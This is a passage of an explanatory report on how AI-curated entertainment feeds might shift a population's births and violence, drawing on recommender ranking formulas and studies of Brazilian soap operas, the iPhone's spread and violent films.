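# How far AI-curated entertainment could shift a population's behaviour

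## What is being estimated, and how media effects are measured

An AI-curated entertainment system is a service that uses AI to choose, order or generate the videos, music, stories or posts each user gets. Examples include TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, the "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter), and streaming services that pick the next film or song. Unlike viewers of a television channel, two people who open one of these services at the same moment get different material, depending largely on what each has watched or clicked on before.

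Births, violence and votes are good test cases for how far such a system could change a whole population's behaviour, because governments count all three and researchers have studied how earlier media affected each of them. Nobody has run the direct experiment, in which one country gets a feed tuned to raise its birth rate and a matching country does not. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists the influence of AI systems that distribute content, including social media platforms, among the topics that still need research. Any estimate has to be built from related cases, such as the arrival of television or a trial of a changed feed, which measure different things.

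### How a recommender ranks items

A recommender starts with far more items than anyone could watch and narrows them in steps. *Algorithmic Drivers of Hate Speech on Social Media* (Kalra, 2023) describes these steps on a large Indian platform for images and short videos. Each day, a program called the candidate generator scores about 2 million posts for each user, using information such as the user's age and gender and the tags on each post, and keeps 10,000. A second program, the ranker, takes the top 100 and reorders them according to how that user has responded to similar posts.

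X is the best documented case, since the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of its feed system from the finished feed back to its inputs. The system gathers about 1,700 posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will respond to each one. Filters drop posts that are older than 48 hours, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last step mixes in advertisements.

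The prediction step does most of the work. In the notes to its newer code, X (2026) lists fifteen responses that the model forecasts for every post, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a pause to look, a block and a report. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p is the predicted chance of one response and w is its weight, which is negative for blocks and reports. The posts with the highest scores go into the feed. Pausing on a post is a fairly new addition to the responses counted. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Twitter's 2023 formula did not seem to count such involuntary signals, which was good because people linger over trashy content that they would never choose to share.

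The probabilities are forecasts, but somebody has to choose the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) calls them a judgement by the platform, and an easy one to change. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking one post, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying, while for a second post the chances are 5%, 1% and 2%. Under the weights that Twitter published in 2023 (0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply), the first post scores 0.255 and the second 0.305, so the second ranks higher. In August 2026 X published weights that cut the reply to 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, the scores become 0.17 and 0.135, and the first post ranks higher.

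Generated items change the first stage. A service that can make a video or a song on request no longer depends on what other people upload, and it can produce twenty versions of a scene and let the ranker pick among them. The ranking logic stays the same. Generative models and recommenders are also merging. Bekavac and Mayer cite Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is combining large language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

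### Steering

So far the system has no aim except to hold attention. Steering means deliberately choosing content to move users towards a belief or behaviour, beyond keeping them watching. The simplest way to do it is to add a second term to the score:

score = (w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ) + λd

In this formula, d is the owner's estimate of how far an item would push this user towards the target, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight the owner gives that estimate. At λ = 0 the feed is ordinary. Suppose two videos score 0.305 and 0.290 for some user, and only the second carries the message the owner favours. A bonus of 0.02 puts the second video on top and lowers predicted engagement for that slot by about 5%. With 1,700 candidates for one screen of places, near-ties like this should be common, so small bonuses could change the feed considerably before users noticed it was duller.

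Something close to this has already happened for commercial reasons. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid badge by 4 for followers and by 2 for other viewers. The 2025 version no longer applies those multipliers. It uses the badge as one input to the ranking model, and outsiders cannot tell from the code how much influence the badge has. Critics have also accused Elon Musk, who owns X, of raising his own reach and that of accounts close to his views, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*. Owners also change the formula when they like. In October 2026 Musk announced two changes, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies.

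Changing the engagement weights is a clumsy way to steer a feed, though. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and ran it on a simulated population, using posts from the 2024 US election. Retuning the weights did little to narrow the advantage of posts from unreliable sources, and sometimes widened it. The advantage did narrow under a rule that held a post back until the model predicted it would draw replies and quotes as well as quick taps. So an owner who wants to move a particular kind of content up or down probably needs a term in the algorithm that refers to that content.

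The 2025 code includes an optional layer that produces the labels for such a term, in which Grok, X's language model, marks each post as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code describes the mark as a statistic that does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step that uses it. To favour one side, an owner would need little more than that mark and a value for λ.

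Getting d right is harder. A recommender learns to predict likes because it receives millions of them within seconds. People vote only once every few years, by secret ballot, and a birth comes about nine months after anything that influenced conception, or later. An owner would have to steer by a proxy, such as an item's slant or survey answers, which might not track the behaviour. This is a reason to doubt that an owner could steer births or votes as precisely as watch time.

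### Three routes from a feed to behaviour

The most obvious way media could affect behaviour is through their content. A drama or a news clip may change what viewers believe or what they want. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of field studies, uses this distinction between beliefs and wants to classify theories of persuasion.

Displacement is a change in behaviour caused by the time a medium takes up, regardless of its content. People who spend an evening watching a screen don't spend it at a bar, at a political party meeting or in bed with a partner. A service could therefore lower violence or births even if it showed only cookery programmes. An owner can choose content to influence particular behaviours, but can control displacement only by making the service more or less absorbing.

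Spillover is an effect on people who did not see the content, passed on by those who did. Viewers talk, repost, copy each other and live with other voters, so the effect on a population can be larger than the effect on the audience. If an experiment changes one person's feed and that person's friends are in the comparison group, the friends change a little too, which shrinks the measured gap. Kalra planned for this by assigning whole neighbourhoods, if this was feasible on the platform, with 10,000 neighbourhoods of about 200 users in each treatment group.

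### Why viewers and non-viewers cannot simply be compared

Comparing what people watch with what they believe does not by itself show that the media changed their beliefs. DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Political Impact of Media Bias* gives an example from 2003. In a survey of 8,634 Americans, 33% of Fox News viewers wrongly believed that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, against 22% of the whole sample. If Fox caused the whole difference, it convinced 14% of the viewers who would not otherwise have believed this. But people inclined to believe it may also have been more likely to watch Fox, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations, even after adjusting for party.

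Recommenders make this problem worse because they sort people by taste. Someone who lingers on videos of street fights gets more of them. If that person later hits somebody, their viewing record will contain many violent videos whether or not the videos contributed to the violence.

Randomly assigning who sees a programme makes the two groups alike on average in everything, including traits nobody measured, so a later gap beyond what chance would produce must come from the programme. Such experiments can be unrealistic, however. In one set of laboratory studies that DellaVigna and Kaplan review, a single 30-second political advertisement raised stated support for its sponsor from 53.0% to 56.8%, but the researchers asked about intentions, straight after the viewing. Trials in ordinary life avoid the artificial setting, but their expense usually keeps them small. Platforms can run much larger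 ones. For example, Kalra's plan put 2 million users in each treatment group.

Researchers can't randomly assign television to whole countries, so for questions on that scale they look for natural experiments. These studies rely instead on an accident of timing or geography, such as where a signal reached. The standard example is Fox News, which launched in October 1996 and spread through thousands of local cable companies. Each company decided for itself whether to carry the channel, so by 2000 some towns had it and similar towns did not. DellaVigna and Kaplan argue that, after adjusting for the towns' known characteristics, the channel's availability was close to random. They could then use real election results instead of survey answers.

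Towns with and without a channel may still differ at the outset, so researchers usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that got a medium with the change in places that did not. Say a party rises from 46% to 50% in towns that got a channel, and from 47% to 49% in the others. The first group gained 4 percentage points (pp, the difference between two percentages) and the second gained 2, so the estimated effect is 2 pp. This estimate holds only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the channel, which nobody can observe. Researchers check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, and a study that fails that check deserves little weight.

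These designs also measure different routes of influence. A comparison of whole towns combines the effects of content, displacement and most of the spillover inside each town. A trial that swaps one programme for another of the same length isolates the effect of content. The town comparison is closer to the total effect of a new medium, and the trial is closer to what an owner could add by steering an audience that is already watching.

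### Units of effect, and the persuasion rate

People offered a programme may never watch it, so assignment seldom matches exposure. An intention-to-treat effect is the average difference in outcomes between people assigned to a treatment and those not assigned to it, whether or not they complied. It preserves the fair comparison created by random assignment, but it understates the effect on those who did watch.

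When studies measure attitudes on different scales, researchers convert the results into standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. An effect of 0.1 s.d. moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

For yes-or-no behaviour such as voting for a party, economists often use the persuasion rate, the share of people reached, and not already convinced, whom a message converts. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the formula:

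f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

- f is the persuasion rate, in per cent.
- yT and yC are the shares of the treatment group and the control group who do the thing in question.
- eT and eC are the shares of each group whom the message reached.
- y0 is the share who would have done it with no message at all.

Researchers usually can't observe y0, so they use yC instead, which is safe when few people in the control group saw the message or the effect is small.

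Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for a policy is 52% in towns that got a channel and 50% in towns that did not. In the first set of towns 40% of people watch the channel, in the second nobody does, and baseline support is 50%. Dividing the 0.02 gap in support by the 0.40 exposure gives 0.05, and dividing that by the 0.50 who did not already support the policy gives a persuasion rate of 0.10, or 10%. For comparison, DellaVigna and Kaplan's baseline estimate for Fox News is 4 to 8%.

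A high persuasion rate can accompany a small change in a population's behaviour. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's illustration, mailers raise turnout by only 1 percentage point, but the persuasion rate is 50% because the mailers reached just a tenth of voters, four-fifths of whom would have voted anyway.

*Identifying the effect of persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2022) describes a more serious problem. The formula divides an effect on the people who watch when they get the chance by a baseline for everybody, and those groups can differ a good deal. In the invented example, if the watchers had started at 75% support, the channel would have converted a fifth of the persuadable ones, not a tenth. For the population as a whole, Jun and Lee show only that the true rate is at least the usual figure multiplied by the difference in exposure, here 10% × 0.40, or 4%. Even this minimum assumes that, at least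 on average, the message does not drive people away. If the 60% who never tuned in are also split evenly, the true rate could be as high as 64%, because nobody has seen how those people would respond.

A forecast uses the persuasion rate formula in reverse. The shift in a population, in percentage points (pp), is the persuasion rate times reach (the share of the population that sees the content) times the share not yet convinced. For a message that discourages something, the last factor is the share who would otherwise have done it. At a rate of 10%, with 80% reach and half the people not yet convinced, the shift is 4 pp. But if reach has doubled to get to 80%, the new viewers are people who had passed up the channel before, and applying the old viewers' rate to them is a guess.

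## Births: what the arrival of television and the smartphone changed

Brazil is the best-studied case of entertainment changing how many children people have. Its total fertility rate fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. This rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through every age at that year's birth rates. The government never adopted a population policy, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal. Meanwhile, the share of households with a television rose from about 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991.

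Most Brazilians watched an evening soap opera, or novela, made by the network Rede Globo. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) used the spread of Globo's signal to test whether these programmes contributed to the fall in births.

### Childless heroines and a spreading signal

The three economists coded 115 novelas that Globo showed at 7 and 8 p.m. between 1965 and 1999. Of the main female characters under 50, 72% had no children and 21% had one. Brazilian women aged 40 to 44 had given birth 6.4 times on average in 1970 and 4.9 times in 1991. Nobody seems to have planned this contrast. The novelas did not discuss family planning, and a plot that follows four or five families has no room for many children. But viewers noticed the difference. When a researcher in the 1990s asked a group of women to assemble pictures of television families and ordinary families, the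 television families were small, rich and happy, while the ordinary ones were poor, larger and mostly glum.

Globo began broadcasting in Brazil in 1965. The military government wanted television to unify the country, so it subsidised loans for sets and favoured Globo. It gave broadcasting licences largely to political allies. The signal reached 4 of 3,659 local areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. La Ferrara and her colleagues knew the position, starting year and range of every antenna, so they could work out when each area first received Globo.

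Globo also went to the most developed places first, and people there already had smaller families. A comparison that adjusts only for the year shows 0.29 fewer births per woman in areas with the signal. Comparing each area with itself over time, and adjusting for wealth, schooling, marriage, religion and the supply of doctors and nurses, shrinks the gap to 0.027. More than nine-tenths of the raw difference came from which places got Globo early.

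That small number understates the change, because it counts all the births a woman has ever had, including those from before the signal arrived. So the economists used the ages of the children living in each home, from a 5% sample of the 1991 census, to work out in which years each woman had given birth. This gave them about 2.15 million observations, each covering one woman in one year, and let them test whether a woman was less likely to have a baby in a year when her area already had Globo.

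She was. The chance of a birth fell by 0.6 pp, from an average of about 10% a year, a drop of 6%. Two more years of schooling for the woman went with a drop of the same size. The effect differed by age:

- At 15 to 24 it was close to zero.
- At 25 to 34 the yearly chance fell by 1.1 pp, or 8% of the average for that age.
- At 35 to 44 it fell by 0.65 pp, or 11%.

Women with access to Globo seem to have started having children at the usual age but stopped sooner, and most of Brazil's fertility decline came from women stopping sooner. The effect was larger in poorer and less educated homes. In the economists' model, it is about 1.1 percentage points where the head of the household had no schooling and falls to zero at around eight years of schooling.

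They also ran tests that should find no effect, and some of the results are less reassuring than they look. Past birth rates did not predict when Globo would reach an area. But among areas that did not yet have the signal, those that would get it by the next census had 0.042 fewer births per woman than the rest. This difference could be chance, but it is larger than the 0.027 that the economists attribute to Globo. Births to women aged 45 to 54, who have very few babies, also fell slightly, and the fall only just missed statistical significance.

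The journal version, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), kept the main conclusions and reduced the estimate a little. *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2015), a survey co-written by one of the study's authors, gives the published estimate as 0.5 percentage points, which is 5% of the average and equivalent to 1.6 years of schooling. It also reports that births were not already falling faster in the areas about to get Globo, and that the drop began exactly one year after the signal arrived. Pregnancy takes nine months, so this is about as early as an effect could show up. These results are better evidence than the 2008 tests.

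### The stories or the television set

Globo could affect births through its stories, or by giving people a reason to spend the evening in front of a screen. La Ferrara and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking at what parents called their children. In 33% of the areas that had Globo by 1994, at least one of the 20 most common names for babies born that year belonged to a main character in that year's novelas. In areas without the signal, the figure was 8.5%. That is only four of the 47 such areas in the sample, but the gap is too wide to be chance. Parents were watching closely enough to borrow names, though choosing a name is a much smaller decision than deciding against a child.

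The rival network SBT started in 1980 and relied on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas that Brazilians did not see as portraits of their own lives. Its arrival had no statistically significant effect on births, but few areas had SBT without also having Globo. In the areas without Globo, SBT's estimated effect is a fall of 0.48 pp in the yearly chance of a birth, with a margin of error of about 0.74 either way. An effect as large as Globo's is well within that range, so the evidence is, as the economists said, suggestive.

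A comparison in the published version is more persuasive. According to the IDB (the Inter-American Development Bank, where two of the three economists worked), births fell more in the years just after novelas that showed characters rising in society. DellaVigna and La Ferrara add that births also fell more among women close in age to the heroine. An area's antenna does not change when the plot does, so viewing time should stay roughly the same while the content varies. A popular plot could still draw a bigger audience, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the stories from the effect of time spent watching. On balance, though, the stories probably caused some of the fall in births.

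### How much of Brazil's decline this explains

The total fertility rate is the sum of a woman's chances of giving birth at each of the 35 ages from 15 to 49. If Globo lowered each of those chances by 0.5 percentage points, it lowered the total by 0.175 children per woman, and at 0.6 points by 0.21. Brazil's rate fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. Even if Globo's signal had reached nobody in 1970 and everybody in 1991, it would account for 6 to 7% of the fall. DellaVigna and La Ferrara give about 7% for 1980 to 1991 alone.

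In the area figures, which give a rougher check, each extra year of Globo was associated with 0.009 fewer births per woman. By 1991 the average area had received the signal for at most 7.8 years, which would account for 0.07 of the 0.62 drop in the average number of births between the 1970 and 1991 censuses, or at most 12%. About nine-tenths of the decline therefore had other causes, and rising education was probably a large one.

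These estimates could be too low, because women without Globo may have picked up its ideas from relatives who watched it. Some of this spillover is likely, since La Ferrara and colleagues found that women who had moved from an area with Globo had fewer births afterwards, as though the effect had lasted after the move.

The novelas lowered a woman's yearly chance of giving birth by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, from about 10%. With a television in 81% of homes, this means they prevented about 6 or 7% of the births that their viewers would otherwise have had. The true persuasion rate is probably a little higher, because fewer homes had sets in the early 1980s.

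### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (Robert Jensen and Emily Oster, 2009) had data on women's attitudes as well as births, whereas Brazil's census recorded only births. It followed 180 villages in five Indian states from 2001 to 2003, and 21 of them got cable television in that time. According to DellaVigna and La Ferrara's summary, women in the villages that got cable named fewer situations in which a husband may beat his wife, had a weaker preference for sons, gained more say in household decisions and were less likely to be pregnant. Attitudes in these villages had not been changing differently before cable arrived, and villages that would get cable later showed no effect in advance.

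The changes came within a year or two, so a new medium can influence births that quickly. But 21 villages is a small sample, and it would be hard to rule out the effect of anything else that arrived with cable, such as a new road. The evidence on attitudes comes from interviews, and women may have learned from television which answers sound modern. The economists also did not record what the villagers watched, so their study cannot separate the effect of the programmes from the effect of time taken from other activities.

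### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

In June 2009 the American channel MTV began showing *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series that followed teenagers through late pregnancy and the first months of motherhood. It made early parenthood look exhausting. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that the series reduced teenage births by 4.3%. An earlier draft had estimated 5.7%, which was a third of the fall in US teenage births over the 18 months after the series began. By the same reasoning, 4.3% is about a quarter.

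The whole country got the series on the same day, so Kearney and Levine could not compare places with and without it. Instead, they compared local television markets with different levels of viewing. Teenagers who are likely to become pregnant may also be more likely to watch a programme about pregnancy, so Kearney and Levine did not use the programme's ratings directly but predicted them from how popular MTV had been in each market before the series existed. After the series began, teenage births fell faster in markets where MTV had been more popular. Google searches and tweets about birth control and abortion also jumped when new episodes came out, which shows that viewers took an interest, but not that they had fewer babies.

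David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner circulated a challenge in 2016 and published it as *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (2020). The effect disappeared when they let birth rates follow different paths according to either the racial and ethnic make-up or the unemployment rate that each market had before the series began. They also extended the data further back and tested false, earlier start dates, and found "effects" in years when the series could not have had any.

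Kearney and Levine replied in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016) that the critics had reproduced all their original results. They saw no sign that the markets had followed different trends in the years they had studied, 2005 to 2010. They argued that a spurious effect in one earlier period does not invalidate a clear break when the series began, and nearly every other version of their analysis gave a similar result.

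Ariella Kahn-Lang and Kevin Lang (2020) used this dispute as the main example in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*. They argue that researchers must explain why the groups differed at the start and why the same cause would not make them diverge later. Similar earlier trends don't guarantee this, and failing to detect a difference in those trends doesn't prove that there was none. By that standard, the 4.3% estimate is weak, because MTV's popularity did not vary at random and the result depends on how researchers adjust for differences between places where it was more and less popular. The series may have prevented some births, but nobody has shown how many.

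AI-curated entertainment would be even harder to study this way, because it tends to reach a whole country within a few years and people choose how much they use it.

### Displacement

A medium can also change births without having anything to say about families. DellaVigna and La Ferrara set this out in a simple model. People divide their time among activities according to what they enjoy, without considering how an evening's viewing will affect the number of children they have. Each activity nevertheless has some effect on births. If a medium becomes a little more attractive, the change in births is proportional to

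s × (a − ā)

Here s is the share of time people already spend on the medium, a is the effect of an hour of it on births, and ā is the average effect of an hour across everything they do. Suppose watching a film has no effect on births, so a is zero. If the film replaces parties and evenings with a partner, ā is positive and births still fall, but if it replaces overtime at the office, births may not change.

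Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, calculate from American time diaries that people aged 15 to 19 spent 141 minutes a day with friends outside school and work in 2003, and 43 minutes in 2024. Among people aged 20 to 24, the figure fell from 107 minutes to 49. These trends can't show that phones caused the fall. But trials that paid people to leave Facebook, which a later section covers, found that they spent more time with friends and family, so social media does displace some of that time.

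### The iPhone on one network

A business deal made AT&T the only American phone company selling the iPhone from June 2007 to February 2011, and AT&T's fast mobile network covered some counties and not others. Caitlin Myers and Ezekiel Hooper used this as a natural experiment, comparing 914 counties where the network covered more than 90% of people with 1,399 where it covered less than 10%. They left out the 794 in between. Nearly all babies born in 2007 were conceived before the iPhone's launch, so 2008 is the first year in which the phone could have had much effect on births.

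Between 2007 and 2011 teenage births fell by 26.0% in the covered counties and by 13.8% in the others. The two groups of counties differed greatly, so Myers and Hooper used two methods to make the comparison fairer. One gives extra weight to the uncovered counties that most resemble covered ones in race, politics and urban population. The other, synthetic difference-in-differences, weights the uncovered counties so that their birth rates before 2008 moved in parallel with those of the covered counties. The table shows the average change in births over 2008 to 2011 under each method.

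| Mother's age | Matched on characteristics | Matched on earlier birth trends |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% (could be chance) | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4% (could be chance) | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4% (could be chance) | −2.5% |

Myers and Hooper then estimated how many births each county would have had without the iPhone. The general fertility rate, which is births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, fell by 6.2 between 2007 and 2011. They estimate that the iPhone accounts for 2.1 to 3.2 of that fall, or 33 to 52%.

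They tested the design on Verizon and Sprint, which did not sell the iPhone in 2008 and 2009. If good mobile coverage from any company went with falling births, counties served by Verizon or Sprint but not AT&T should also show a drop in those years. Teenage births showed no drop. Phones running Android, Google's rival system, reached both networks in late 2009, and by 2011 teenage births in the Sprint counties were about 8% lower. The drop in the Verizon counties was about 3% and could be due to chance.

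These placebo tests are null only for teenagers, though the paper's abstract describes them as null. In the Sprint counties, births to women aged 20 to 24 were 3.1% lower in 2008 and 2009, before smartphones could explain the difference. In the Verizon counties, women aged 25 to 39 had 3 to 5% fewer births in the same years. Myers and Hooper acknowledge the problem at older ages and base their main claim on women under 25.

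That caution applies to the 33 to 52%, because that figure adds up the effects for all six age groups. In the paper's own calculation, the phone explains 20 to 35% of the fall among women aged 15 to 29, the group the design studies best, and 21 to 31% among teenagers alone. The overall share is higher because it includes births that women over 30 would supposedly have had without the phone, and the design did poorly on its own tests at those ages.

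### City counties, the recession and Black women

In the average covered county, two-thirds of people lived in urban areas, compared with 28% in uncovered counties, and household incomes were about 30% higher. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *my take on that iphone fertility paper* (2026) points out that births had been falling faster in cities, which would exaggerate the effect of anything that reached cities first. The demographer Jennifer Dowd, in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, calls this problem potentially insurmountable and says that the statistical adjustments are reasonable but not magic. Myers responds in Connecticut Public's *Can smartphones help explain the drop in birth rates?* (2026) that the results hold when she accounts for population density and the local economy.

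Few uncovered counties look like cities, so the method that matches on characteristics relies heavily on a handful of them, and its 1,399 comparison counties provide only as much information as 77 would. Under that method, births to young women in covered counties had begun to drop in 2006, a year before the launch. When Myers and Hooper pretended that the phone had arrived in 2006, they found a fall of about 4% at ages 20 to 24, more than the 3.2% they attribute to the real launch. The method that matches on trends does better on such tests. They also repeated it on the 369 covered counties where T-Mobile, the first company to sell an Android phone, had little coverage. These counties were more rural than the full covered group. The effect remained, but it shrank from 8% to about 4 to 5% for teenagers and vanished at ages 25 to 29. I would not expect any effect to remain if city living explained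 everything, but it may well explain a good part of the larger estimate.

The phone also arrived just before the worst recession in decades, and people have fewer children when work is scarce. Myers and Hooper adjusted for each county's unemployment, poverty, incomes and house prices, along with state policies on contraception, abortion and welfare. The effect on teenagers shrank by about 15% under one method and 22% under the other, so the economy can't explain all of it unless these measures miss what young people in particular went through. The birth rate also didn't recover during the long expansion after 2010, which counts against the recession as the main cause but doesn't show that phones were.

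The estimated effect on births was a fall of 4.2% among White women and 4.9% among Hispanic women, but a rise of 1.0% among Black women, which could be chance. Myers and Hooper suggest that Black Americans may have taken up Android phones instead, but the networks that served the uncovered counties had no Android phones until late 2009. Birth rates have fallen since 2007 in nearly every group of American women, including Black women. Something other than the iPhone must therefore have lowered the birth rate among Black women, and it may have lowered other women's too.

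Two other results fit poorly with the idea that phones keep young people from meeting. The effect was almost the same for married (3.9%) and unmarried women (4.3%), and the same for first and later births. If phones mainly stopped couples from forming, first births to single women should have fallen most. In a national survey, the share of women aged 15 to 19 who had had sex in the past month barely changed, from 24% in 2002 to 25% in 2017–2019, while contraceptive use at last sex rose from 84% to 94%. Sex did become less common among women in their late twenties and early thirties, so displacement is a better explanation at those ages than among teenagers, where the estimated effect is largest.

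The size of the effect is also hard to explain. In May 2011 about 12% of women and 13% of men aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone. Myers and Hooper calculate that, if couples formed at random, about 27% of pairs in covered counties would include an owner. To produce the measured drop, those pairs would need to have 14 to 37% fewer births, and teenage pairs 40 to 56% fewer. Teenage births were also already about 6% lower on average in 2008 and 2009, when iPhones were newer and presumably rarer. Spillover could explain the size of the effect, since people without phones also miss out when nobody organises a party. Otherwise the estimate is too high.

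### When everyone else is on the phone

*The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) bases its theory on that spillover. In this theory, each teenager wants to be where the others are, which means meeting in person when few have smartphones. As phones become cheaper, enough teenagers eventually move online that going out is no longer worthwhile, and meeting in person collapses quickly. Teenagers then spend less unplanned time together, so there are fewer unintended pregnancies.

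The two economists find that the trend in teenage fertility shifted downwards at about the same time, around 2007, across 128 countries. To test for a causal effect, they use the fact that rugged American counties got good mobile and broadband coverage later, because networks are expensive to build in hilly areas. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The collapse of teen fertility in the digital era* (2026), reports that coverage lowered teenage births and that a similar design in England and Wales gives the same result for teenage conceptions. It also reports that, in time diaries, in-person socialising among teenagers roughly halved while digital leisure roughly tripled. The terrain test also links coverage to a surge in teenage suicides.

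Because the break in trend came in so many countries at once, an explanation specific to the United States, such as a state's abortion law or a television series, is unlikely. The shared timing is weaker evidence for phones over the financial crisis, which was also worldwide. The test based on terrain avoids that problem, but it assumes that hills affect births only through phone coverage. Rugged counties also differ from flat ones in jobs, incomes and distance to a clinic, which could also affect births.

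The magazine Reason (2026) objects that birth rates were falling long before smartphones existed, and Brazil's did fall a very long way without them. But the American rate stayed between 65 and 70 births per 1,000 women from 1980 to 2007, then dropped to 54 by 2024. A long-running decline elsewhere does not explain that drop.

### Why a fall that nobody chose is not a steering wheel

In DellaVigna and La Ferrara's model, the arrival of a medium changes s, the share of time people spend on it. Steering leaves s roughly unchanged and changes a, the effect of an hour of the medium, so the change in births is s multiplied by the change in a. An owner can therefore learn very little about the effect of steering from an estimate of the effect of arrival. The iPhone estimates compare having the phone with not having it. They also predate TikTok and combine the effects of everything the phone made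 possible, from messaging to pornography and advice on contraception.

The displacement effect also works in only one direction. An owner who wanted fewer births could make the service more absorbing, which it already tries to do. If it made the service less absorbing to raise births, users would probably move to a rival app instead of going out. It could instead keep its audience and show them appealing stories about large families, but the stories' effect would have to outweigh that of the hours spent watching them. Myers and Hooper estimate that the phone lowered births among all women aged 15 to 44 by 4.8%. If that is right, pro-family content as powerful as Globo's novelas would do little more than offset that fall.

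Matching Globo's effect on births would be difficult. Between 60 and 80 million people followed a typical novela, on a network with hardly any competition, and many of the women watching already had several children. Stopping was easy for them and may have been what they wanted. Having another child takes money and years of work, and even cash persuades few people to do it. Myers and Hooper cite a review of about two dozen studies in which benefits worth 10% of a household's income raised birth rates by only 0.5 to 4.1%, partly because people had children sooner than they otherwise would have.

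None of the television or phone studies described here found that either medium raised births. Few of the people who made the programmes were trying to change births in either direction, and the radio trial on contraception in Burkina Faso (covered in a later section) aimed to reduce unplanned pregnancies. The evidence that entertainment can lower births by around 5% over a decade is fairly good. To forecast a similar rise, one would have to assume that entertainment can raise births as effectively as it lowers them, and the results for cash benefits are a reason to doubt that.

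## Violence: studies of films, hate radio and online content

Violence is easier than births to link to what people watched, because police record the hour of an assault. Researchers can compare viewing on a Saturday evening with the violence that followed that night.

### Violent films and assaults on the same night

In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), Dahl and DellaVigna used the release dates of films in American cinemas as a natural experiment. Blockbusters earn most of their money in their first few weekends, and some are far more violent than others, so the number of people watching violence in cinemas varies from week to week. Using a website that scores films for violence, they sorted the films of 1995 to 2004 into strongly violent, such as *Hannibal*, mildly violent, such as *Spider-Man*, and non-violent, such as *Runaway Bride*. Strongly violent films drew 12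 million people on some weekends and almost nobody on others. Dahl and DellaVigna compared each day's audience with the assaults and threats that police recorded that day.

Rain might increase cinema audiences and also reduce street fights, so "Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?" adjusts for weather, season, holidays and nights with high television viewing. It also replaces each weekend's audience with a prediction based on the following weekend's. Ticket sales fall at a predictable rate after a release, so the later audience reflects a film's popularity but not the earlier weekend's weather. These corrections made the link between violent films and lower crime stronger.

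Dahl and DellaVigna found that violent crime between 6 p.m. and midnight fell by 1.3% for each million people watching a strongly violent film and by 1.1% for each million watching a mildly violent one. Between midnight and 6 a.m., after the audience had left, it fell by 1.9% and 2.1% respectively. Non-violent films had no clear effect. If 12 million people saw strongly violent films over a weekend, or about 4 million a day, evening violent crime would be about 5% lower. The researchers estimate that violent films prevented roughly 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

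The fall in evening assaults is easier to explain, because people in a cinema can't get into fights in bars. A million viewers were only about 0.36% of Americans, so a 1.3% fall means they would otherwise have committed assaults at nearly four times the average rate. That is believable for audiences with many young men. Films that appealed especially to young men lowered crime even after adjusting for the films' violence. The fall after midnight probably has more to do with alcohol, which cinemas did not serve. Assaults involving alcohol or drugs fell more than others, and the fall was larger among offenders just over the legal drinking age than among those just under it.

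Assaults did not rise on the following Monday and Tuesday, or one, two or three weeks later, so people had not just postponed their fights. But the study cannot measure any effect of watching violent films for years.

### Why laboratory studies point the other way

In laboratory experiments, psychologists show children or students a short violent clip and find that they behave more aggressively straight afterwards than people who saw a calm one. Dahl and DellaVigna show that this can be true even if violent films reduce crime. In their model, the effect of a larger audience on violence is

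β = x(α_y − σ_y) + (1 − x)(α_o − σ_o)

Here x is the share of the audience that is young, α is the violence that follows from watching the film, and σ is the violence that would have followed from whatever the audience would otherwise have done. The subscripts y and o stand for young and old.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million young people commit 50 assaults after an ordinary night out, 10 after a non-violent film and 15 after a violent one. A laboratory experiment compares the two films and would find that violence on screen adds 5 assaults. The box-office study compares the violent film with the night out and would find 35 fewer assaults. By making some assumptions about who attends which films, Dahl and DellaVigna estimated both effects. They found that violent films led to more violence than non-violent ones, but that this increase was smaller than the reduction from keeping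 people away from other activities.

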